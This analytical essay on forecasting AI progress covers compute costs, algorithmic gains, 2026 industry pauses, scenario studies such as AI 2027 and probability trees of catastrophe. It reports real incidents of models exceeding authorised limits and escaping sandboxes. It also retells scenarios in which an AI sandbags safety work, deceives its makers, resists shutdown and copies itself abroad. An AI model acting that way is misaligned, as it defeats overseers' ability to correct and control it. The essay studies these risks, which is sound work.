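Barnett and colleagues don't show the calculation behind their claim that GPT-4 came only two years after the necessary computation became available, but a rough version is easy to make. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's V100 chip, launched in 2017, can do up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A developer running V100s at 35 per cent of that speed for ninety days would have needed about 62,000 of them. At around $9,000 each, they would have cost about $560 million, roughly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2018. With the faster A100 chip, launched in 2020, the developer would have needed only about 25,000.

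A very rich and determined buyer could therefore have had the chips by the end of 2018, while a more cautious one might have waited until 2021. The claim is reasonable to the extent that this delay, between one and four years, was short compared with the delays for many inventions of earlier centuries.

But how much computation a developer needs depends on what it knows. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many as GPT-4, and scored 133 to GPT-4's 126. About 10,000 V100s could have done that much computation in ninety days. If somebody in 2018 had known everything DeepSeek knew in 2024, a shortage of chips probably wouldn't have stopped them from building a better model than GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair, since the V100 had less memory and DeepSeek had better training data. Even so, it suggests that a lack of ideas delayed GPT-4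 as well as a lack of chips, and perhaps delayed it longer.

Other companies also did not take the opportunity as soon as it appeared. Google had invented the transformer and designed its own AI chips, yet OpenAI built GPT-4, and no other company matched it for almost a year. Cheap computation made GPT-4 possible, but a company still had to risk hundreds of millions of dollars to build it.

### Methods that happened to suit the chips

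The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas sometimes win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. By the late 1980s researchers knew how to train networks with several layers, but training requires many simultaneous multiplications, which ordinary processors did poorly. Companies then developed graphics chips for video games, which needed much the same arithmetic. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a group from Stanford and Nvidia trained a network of about the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

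Without video games, AI researchers might have waited years longer for a suitable chip, since few investors would have paid to design one for an unproven method. They might also have put more effort into methods that ran well on ordinary processors. The lottery can now reinforce itself as Arthur described, because companies design chips for transformers, which makes other kinds of model look slow. But AI companies can afford to make chips for a new idea if it looks promising enough. Google, for example, began using its own AI chips in 2015.

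*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain it could explain to one design change, the replacement of the LSTM with the transformer. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important improvements from that period in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other known improvements added a further gain of less than tenfold. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grows with the amount of computation. When they included this effect, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

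If a design's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, one that is twice as efficient in a small trial will be 128 times as efficient after six such increases. Because the transformer's advantage grew with computation, researchers had more to gain from finding something like it as computers became more powerful, and others might well have found it if Google's team hadn't. But a good design can look ordinary in small trials, so the industry could have overlooked a better one that nobody has tried on a large scale.

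The capabilities index also shows the effect of a change in method. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by 6 points a year among models without extended reasoning, and by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared. (An analysis that dated the change to April 2024 found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.) At the slower rate, the leading score would not have reached its June 2026 level until 2029. This comparison overstates what OpenAI's decision to build o1 contributed, because other companies would probably have tried something similar soon.

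Since late 2024 the leading score has risen in nearly a straight line. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, a score of 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. A forecaster who extended the line from 2025 would have done well without knowing which company or model would lead, but one who extended it from early 2024 would have been almost twenty points too low by June 2026.

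### Companies that slowed down

The companies made all of this progress while trying to go fast. In 2026 some of them deliberately slowed down, which gives a first, small test of the effects of restraint.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Dafoe's account of competition would lead us to expect this, even from a company whose leaders worry about the technology.

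In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Several slowdowns followed. The table lists the main ones and is based on five sources from 2026: OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*.

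| Company and month | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by trial and reward for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of such training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Training in some higher-risk simulated environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Less than two weeks |
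| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

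Anthropic's delay is different because, by its own account, no incident caused it. The company said it wanted a higher standard of safety before training its next generation of models. According to UA.News, it had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

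### From promises to rules

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies and coordinating the speed of development. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

The companies found it easier to agree on safety than to act on it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time. The obstacles they list are competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump, whose government didn't want to lose its lead over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI said it would hold off that year while it worked on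 safety, but Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion.

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by the start of December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

The companies then asked for stronger measures. On 30 November Amodei proposed that American law require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit.

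Amodei's proposed waiting period would change the date at which AI reaches a given ability, while audits and evaluators might change who controls it. Altman and Brockman's proposed limits would restrict the ability itself, at least until someone proved that it was safe to go further. If governments enforced such limits everywhere and no one ever proved this, the capability endpoint would depend on the route.

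David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected that Amodei's rules would favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over small ones. His commercial point also matters for the control outcome, because if only three companies could afford to follow the rules, they would be left in charge. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticises Anthropic from the other side, arguing that by racing to build superintelligence while trying to set a good example, the company encourages others to copy the racing as well.

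### Whether the trend moved

There is no sign in the index so far that the slowdowns affected the overall pace of AI, but an effect would be hard to detect. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay would lower the leading score by about 1.6 points. Epoch AI's trend line predicts a leading score of about 169 for early December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 165 to 175, so a drop of that size would fall within the forecast's uncertainty. The trend line was fitted to models released before the first pause, so it forecasts this period rather than measuring it.

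A delay by one company is likely to have little lasting effect on the record for AI capability. Suppose three companies take turns setting a new record, seven weeks apart. If the second company releases its model six weeks late, the record stands for thirteen weeks instead of seven. A week later, the third company releases its model on schedule, and the record is where it would have been anyway. If all three companies wait six weeks, every later record comes six weeks late. Real companies aren't so evenly matched, and a delay by the strongest would matter more, but only a shared delay reliably postpones new records.

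GPT-6 Astra scored 167, slightly above the 165 that Epoch AI's trend line gives for 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing the model. But OpenAI had probably done most of the training before the August pauses, so the score is weak evidence about how much the pauses slowed progress.

The waiting period Amodei wants written into law could have a much larger effect. If companies now take six months to go from one generation of models to the next, and could do nothing useful while they waited, a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow progress by a quarter to a third. The index would then rise by about 9 to 10 points a year, and three years of progress would take four to four and a half years. The slowdown would be smaller in practice because companies would use some of the time to prepare. The waiting period would also apply only to companies under American law, and the leading Chinese developers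 are about seven months behind.

Holding back releases could also make the public record less informative. Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. A company that withholds a model may still use it for its own research, so the scores of released models could level off while progress inside the company continued. Rivals who seemed half a year behind might be much further back, and governments would find it harder to tell who was ahead and by how much.

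## Scenario studies and probability trees

A forecaster can extend Epoch AI's trend line into 2027, but can't use a trend line to predict how a government would react to news that a company's best AI had been deceiving the company. Researchers explore such events by writing scenarios, which are stories about how the future could go. Some also draw probability trees, which break a possible future into steps and give each step a probability.

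Scenario writers choose what to vary. They may keep something the same in every story because they think it would happen on any route, or only because changing it would make the project too long. Several stories that take different routes to the same end therefore don't necessarily show that the end is fixed. A reader needs to know what the writers held fixed, what they varied, and where the stories diverge.

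### One story with two endings

The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The forecasters wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and wrote another the same way. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

In the shared part of the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses its AI mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. China steals a later model, Agent-2, in February 2027. In March the next model, Agent-3, takes over the company's coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithms still improve only four times as fast as without AI, because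 extra coding helps less and less. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and algorithms improve fifty times as fast as without AI.

Agent-4 has goals that OpenBrain didn't intend, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. Researchers grow suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its safety work, as if it had been using its intelligence to do that work badly. In October somebody leaks their warning to the *New York Times*. The company and the government form an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while the leading Chinese company is only two months behind.

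The committee's decision is the branch point, the event after which different futures follow. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on with Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending, it stops.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Factories make a million robots a month | End of 2028 | Forecast for mid-2028 |
| America and China agree a deal, which their AI systems negotiate | 2029 | July 2028 |
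| Which AI systems deceive their owners about the deal | Both | Only the Chinese one |
| Who is in control in 2030 | AI, which kills everyone | A small committee or elected governments |

In both branches, superintelligence arrives and robots build a new economy. The arrival dates are only four months apart, but the control outcomes are very different. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members could have reversed the result by switching sides.

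AI 2027 shows what it would look like if AI capabilities reached a fixed endpoint but human control could still be kept or lost, but it isn't evidence that the world works this way. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. It then looked for the most likely way that people could end up in control from the same starting point.

The AI Futures Project's slowdown ending depends on much more than a vote. OpenBrain first cuts the private channel through which half a million copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers then isolate older copies and ask each one the same questions. Unable to coordinate their lies, the copies contradict one another, which finally persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, against 70-fold for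 Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead and regains it largely because the President has five American rivals sell it most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computation from 20 to 50 per cent. Researchers also have to find a training method that gives AI the intended goals, and they do so within about two months.

Even then, the committee that commands the AI could either share its power with Congress or keep it, probably for good. The slowdown ending is therefore closer to two endings, one with something like democracy and one with a permanent oligarchy.

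The AI Futures Project itself describes the technical assumptions in the slowdown ending as optimistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls that ending full of wildly optimistic miracles and the race ending the only realistic path. If that is right, the vote is hardly a branch point, because it would change when and how humanity is defeated but not whether it is.

### Later scenarios from the same forecasters

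One way to find out how much a story depends on an assumption is to change the assumption and rewrite the story. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the dates the same but makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind it, which fits the industry in 2026 better, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

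Agent-4 expects its makers to discover that it is deceiving them, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and allies with the leading Chinese AI. When the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, other copies survive abroad. In November 2027 it spreads its parameters across the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people were safe from Agent-4 once they had proved it was deceiving them and switched it off, but in this scenario they take those steps too late.

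The new story shows that the old one depended on Agent-4 giving up quietly. The effect of closer rivals is harder to judge, because the new story changed both the rivals and Agent-4's behavior. Separating the two effects would require two more stories, one with close rivals and a docile Agent-4, and one with a clear leader and a defiant Agent-4. The AI Futures Project also made several smaller changes, such as slightly easier alignment and a somewhat more competent American government. It expects much the same events if superhuman AI arrives in 2030 or 2035, because it thinks the story depends more on how fast take-off is than on when it begins.

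In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the American and Chinese governments act and delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecasters think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. They therefore treat the arrival of superintelligence as fixed, its date as open, and whether people can control it as dependent on the date.

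Their plan relies on a deal in which each country can check that the other is complying. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and, as Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios, publish everything except the models' parameters. Rodriguez and Cox describe the extra time as a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep their choices reversible.

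A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centres would then be useless, so the commenter wants to restrict the publication of AI research. Another commenter replies that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with computation, which supports the reply for past progress but not necessarily for undiscovered algorithms.

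The deal might still fail if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, because each could run it without the other finding out. For the deal to hold, both would have to believe that superintelligence was too dangerous to use even in secret. The plan therefore works best if progress keeps requiring buildings that inspectors can see. The scenario includes an alternative, Plan S, which commenters describe as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. Someone replying on the project's behalf said Plan S might even be better than the main plan.

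### Scenario sets

In a scenario set, researchers start from a list of uncertainties and write a short story for each of several combinations. They give up detail to cover more futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (July 2025) contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

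The Centre for Future Generations arrived at these two questions through a longer process. It listed 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. The questions include whether AI could make the whole of AI research at least three times as fast, whether one developer is at least a year ahead, and whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have a binding agreement to limit AI. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types.

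Ruling out a single pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, so each such judgement matters a lot. For example, the team ruled out an all-out American–Chinese race without AI that automates AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't otherwise see AI as urgent enough. That is plausible, but by Dafoe's account fear of a rival might be enough.

The team also left out futures with powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses on a large scale. It did so because it thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, not because it thought the others were unlikely. This is a reasonable choice for a planning exercise, but it means that the scenarios' pattern of open models always leading to trouble is not a finding.

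Yes-or-no questions also don't show how close the world is to a threshold. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in late 2026. The answer to the question about automated research would still be no, the same as if AI had not sped up progress at all.

Plateau, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, branches on the result of one training run. AI progress is slowing in early 2027 when a company called FrontierAI gambles on a run with five times as much computation as any public model has used. In one ending the run fails, investors leave, companies concentrate on useful products, and by 2029 most people treat AI as an ordinary tool. In the other ending the run succeeds. Four months later a rival releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, and in December a group removes its safeguards. Hackers then use it to overwhelm small companies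 and local governments. Better technology makes the world worse in this ending, mostly because nobody has prepared for it.

The British government's newer set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: how capable AI becomes, who can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how well countries cooperate. These scores can be combined in 15,625 ways, so the five scenarios can only sample the possibilities. For the original 2023 version, the office defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, cut the resulting 32 combinations to 13, and had experts vote for the final five.

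The five scenarios follow three paths for AI capability up to 2030. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks. Few organisations adopt AI in Slow Burn, and security measures contain most harms. Adoption is much wider in Open Frontier, and security measures are less able to contain harms. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most mental tasks. People still take part in most work in Augmented Growth and find many new roles. In Transformation Economy, AI pushes people out of most tasks, and much of the profit goes abroad.

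In each of these pairs, equally capable AI has very different consequences. The fifth scenario, Take-Off, is unpaired. In it, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, some systems have dangerous goals, and companies neglect safety because they are racing. Without a version in which take-off goes well, a reader can't tell whether the office thinks fast progress leads to these problems or merely chose the case that most needs preparation.

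The Government Office for Science left British government action out of its scenarios so that officials could add a policy and see what difference it might make. This is sensible for testing policies, but it also means the scenarios' bad results are not predictions. The office says that better futures are possible with the right intervention. Other governments do act in the scenarios, for instance by agreeing international standards in Augmented Growth.

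In all these studies, capability varies mainly because of technical limits or government action. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on new technologies, asked in *AI Pathways* (2025) what might happen by 2035 if people deliberately built different kinds of AI. In one future, developers build powerful specialised tools and hold back from general systems that act by themselves. The other follows an approach called d/acc (the d stands mainly for "defensive" and "decentralised"), in which people focus on protective technologies and no single group controls the most important systems. Such stories can show that a world without general-purpose AI agents would be attractive, but not that competing companies would keep to it, and Barnett and colleagues deny that they would.

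In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute a different assumption, which *AI 2027* makes long before its branch point, that a lead in AI research would turn within months into power over everything else. They think AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect much human work to shift towards supervising AI, which would leave people in control.

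Narayanan and Kapoor later published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a very strong form of AGI, but that such AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They also agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. Both sides therefore agree on much of what would follow from such AGI, but they still disagree about whether it is coming soon.

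### Choices and facts at a branch point

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, by the Japanese scientist Koichi Takahashi, is the clearest early statement that both fixed and open elements shape AI's future. It appeared in Japanese in 2018 and in English in 2023. Takahashi holds that people will tend to build technologies that are possible and useful, but that chance events can irreversibly change which path history takes.

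Takahashi describes four possible outcomes. One superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Politics, or conflict between AI systems, might prevent any single system from doing so. Many AI systems might depend on one another and together become almost impossible to stop. Finally, machines might never reach human ability. The first three outcomes differ mainly in who or what is in control, while the fourth differs from them in capability.

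He also names six constraints that could decide between them, including how far machines can improve their own structure, how much energy they need, and how quickly anyone can rebuild factories and power stations. Several of these are questions of fact. Physics already determines the minimum energy an intelligent machine needs, although nobody knows how much that is. In Plateau, FrontierAI gambles on a new training method, and whether it works is also a question of fact that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

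The Oversight Committee's vote in *AI 2027* is a choice, which a government could affect by changing who sits on the committee or what evidence they see. Other branch points are questions of fact, and people can only find out which branch they are on, by research or by waiting. For example, if AI can't exceed human ability at any affordable price, the branches in which it does were never possible.

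Most real branch points probably mix the two. Whether developers can make superintelligence safe depends partly on how hard the problem is and partly on how long they work on it before they build a superintelligence.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Scenarios show how one event could lead to another, but not how likely the whole chain is. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely accidents are in power stations and aircraft, starting with an accident at the top and working down through its possible causes. An event may need all of its causes, as a fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, or just one of several, as a house can flood from a burst pipe or a swollen river.

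Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied this method to AI in *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis* (2016). They focused on AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, and mapped the combinations of events that could end in catastrophe and the points where people might intervene. They meant the model as a foundation for later estimates. It is now mainly of historical interest, but every tree of this kind still follows two simple rules of arithmetic.

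The first rule applies when an outcome requires every step in a sequence. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent per step it would be about 53 per cent, and at 70 per cent about 12 per cent. Small disagreements about each step can therefore produce large disagreements about the outcome.

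The second rule covers an outcome that needs only one of several routes. If four independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76 per cent. If the routes all succeed or all fail together, that chance is only 30 per cent.

Real routes usually lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared obstacle, such as a lack of chips, blocks all four routes. If it doesn't, each route independently has a 60 per cent chance of success. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49 per cent.

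The argument for a fixed capability endpoint is largely that many developers are trying and only one needs to succeed, so AI companies' reliance on the same chips and designs weakens the argument.

A well-known tree by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has six steps up to 2070:

1. People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities, at an acceptable cost (65 per cent).
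2. They have strong incentives to build and use it (80 per cent).
3. Making such AI safe is much harder than making unsafe AI that still looks attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways (65 per cent).
5. This grows until people have permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. The result is a catastrophe for humanity's whole future (95 per cent).

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The first two steps mostly concern the capability endpoint and have a joint probability of 52 per cent. The other four concern control and have a joint probability of about 10 per cent, given the first two. Someone who became certain that advanced AI was coming would therefore raise the total only to about 10 per cent. The much higher estimates of Yudkowsky and Soares come mainly from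 their view of the later steps.

Trees with many required steps can also mislead, because people often estimate each step on its own and forget that the earlier steps would change their estimates of the later ones. If six steps each have an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all six is 26 per cent. If the first has an 80 per cent chance but each of the other five rises to 95 per cent once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all six is 62 per cent. A tree that describes one route to catastrophe also leaves out the others, so its total is at best a lower limit on the chance of catastrophe.

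The result also depends on which outcome the forecaster puts at the top of the tree. If catastrophe needs six steps with an 80 per cent chance each, its chance is about 26 per cent. But Soares has argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival needs six such steps, the chance of catastrophe is about 74 per cent. The two calculations differ only in which outcome the forecaster expects when a step fails. A careful forecaster would draw both trees and check that the chances of catastrophe and survival add up to 100 per cent.

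The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider how good each possible future would be for people, as well as how likely it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named for the probability of an AI catastrophe, classifies futures that range from extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI to great abundance. They find that even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not building transformative AI. These findings depend on how much people value extra wealth compared with survival, but they don't require knowing the exact probability of extinction.

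Trees are weaker than stories at showing how people respond to events. In *AI 2027* the committee exists only because somebody leaked a memo. A tree could include the leak, but ten such yes-or-no events would produce 1,024 possible paths. Most trees therefore omit nearly all of the route and keep only the steps that seem to decide the outcome.

### Objections to scenarios, and the replies

A vivid story can feel more likely than it is. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them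 alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by providing a reason for it.

A story with twenty independent details, each 90 per cent likely, has only a 12 per cent chance of being entirely right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thinks it is still valuable to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even if a particular one is unlikely. The AI Futures Project adds that concrete predictions let people check later who was right, and that writing out a whole story helps its forecasters notice questions they had missed.

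These are good reasons to write detailed scenarios, but they don't protect readers from the effect. JD Vance, the American vice-president, read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. A politician who remembers its dates and the stolen model may not remember how uncertain the forecasters were. The final stage, in which AI surpasses all humans, takes about a year in the story, but they thought it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking from about ten weeks to five years. They considered 2027 only the most likely single year for AGI, and their median dates were later.

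Readers can also easily accept the shared opening of a branching story without noticing. In every ending of *AI 2027*, by the time the committee votes, one company is far ahead in America, China has stolen a model, and the best AI is working against its makers. The forecasters also assume that from about April 2027 AI will reason in a form people can't read. They say that if it still reasoned mostly in honest English when it took over AI research, people would notice bad goals much more easily and the story would be more hopeful. Whether people can read AI's reasoning could matter more than the vote, but *AI 2027* has no branch in which they still can.

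The AI Futures Project can answer that it states many of these assumptions openly, explored other branches while writing, and invited readers to write their own, starting where they think the story first goes wrong. The scenario with closer rivals does this for two of the assumptions. Still, a reader who sees only two endings may conclude that the future depends on one decision in October 2027, when earlier and less dramatic events may have already determined most of it.

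Scenario sets avoid a single opening but usually leave out probabilities. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work and argues that some uncertainty is too deep to resolve by calculation. Its five scenarios are meant to show which policies hold up in very different futures. This is enough to assess some policies, such as better protection against cyberattacks, which would be useful in all five.

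Other policies are worth their cost only in some futures. Suppose a measure costs £100 million and would save £1 billion in Take-Off but nothing otherwise. It pays for itself on average only if Take-Off has more than a 10 per cent chance. An official who gets five scenarios without probabilities has to guess them, and may treat each scenario as 20 per cent likely because there are five. Rough ranges would be better than nothing, as long as the office made clear how uncertain they were.

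The lack of probabilities also limits what counting scenarios can show. AI becomes more capable in every scenario the Government Office for Science wrote, but the office chose them for their usefulness, not at random from possible futures. The studies aren't independent of one another either. The Centre for Future Generations took early ideas from a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, exchanged informal feedback with the AI Futures Project, and met regularly with other scenario writers to criticise each other's work. This probably improved the scenarios, but it also means that the several ending with superintelligence or a race with China may reflect one shared expectation.

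## Surveys of forecasters and the record of earlier forecasts

Surveys cover a wider range of forecasters than the small group who write scenarios, and they allow a rough test of whether the outcome of AI development is easier to predict than the route. If it is, forecasters should agree more about whether very capable AI will arrive than about when, and their past forecasts should have been more accurate about what would happen than about when.

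### Agreement about the end

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about AGI from April and May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. To count as AGI, an AI system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

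The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

These answers fit the claim that the outcome is easier to predict than the route, but they are a weak test of it. The question covers 74 years, so people who expect very different routes can all answer yes, and an 80 per cent chance is not close to certainty. The dates apply only if AGI arrives, so a forecaster who held these views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and an even chance only by about 2057.

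Such a distant deadline also makes the forecast hard to refute. If 2050 passed without AGI, the same forecaster would still put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 67 per cent. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2065, after nearly forty years of waiting, the chance would have fallen to 50 per cent, and the forecaster still wouldn't be predicting that AGI won't happen.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions, disagreement between the same panel's experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. For example, one expert's forecast might centre on 2035 and another's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast and the variance between them would then both be 100, so learning which expert to trust would remove only half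 of the total.

Experts' forecasts of near-term progress soon looked too low. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete tasks of up to 1.5 hours with 80 per cent reliability, and the experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel was also divided about consequences. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24 per cent that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11 per cent that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. About 58 per cent of experts and 70 per cent of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public. These questions didn't cover who would hold power.

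Katja Grace and colleagues came closer to asking about the control outcome in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of the rest thought it much less likely, so researchers disagree widely about how AI development ends for people, even if most expect AI to become very capable.

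### How wording moves the answer

The same 2023 survey shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. According to the AI Futures Project, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. AI that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, yet researchers put it 69 years later, in the next century.

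Respondents' answers also changed depending on whether the survey named a year and asked for a probability or named a probability and asked for a year. People with settled views would give matching answers to both, so many respondents had probably not thought much about the date before the survey.

At the end of 2025, a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where members of the public predict events, gave even odds of AGI by 2030. That is twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected. The two groups may really disagree, but they also answered different questions, and people who choose to forecast AI on a website may be unusually interested in it.

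The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 30 per cent of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 30 per cent for "rapid". That figure is a prediction of opinions, but is easy to mistake for the chance of rapid progress. After readers complained about how *Introducing LEAP* presented the question, the institute corrected that post and its report. Its AGI question is also about what the panel will think, so forecasters have to guess how readily future members will call something AGI.

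### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the steps where people's reasoning diverges. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and sort the premises into present facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. On whether AI threatens humanity's existence, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts.

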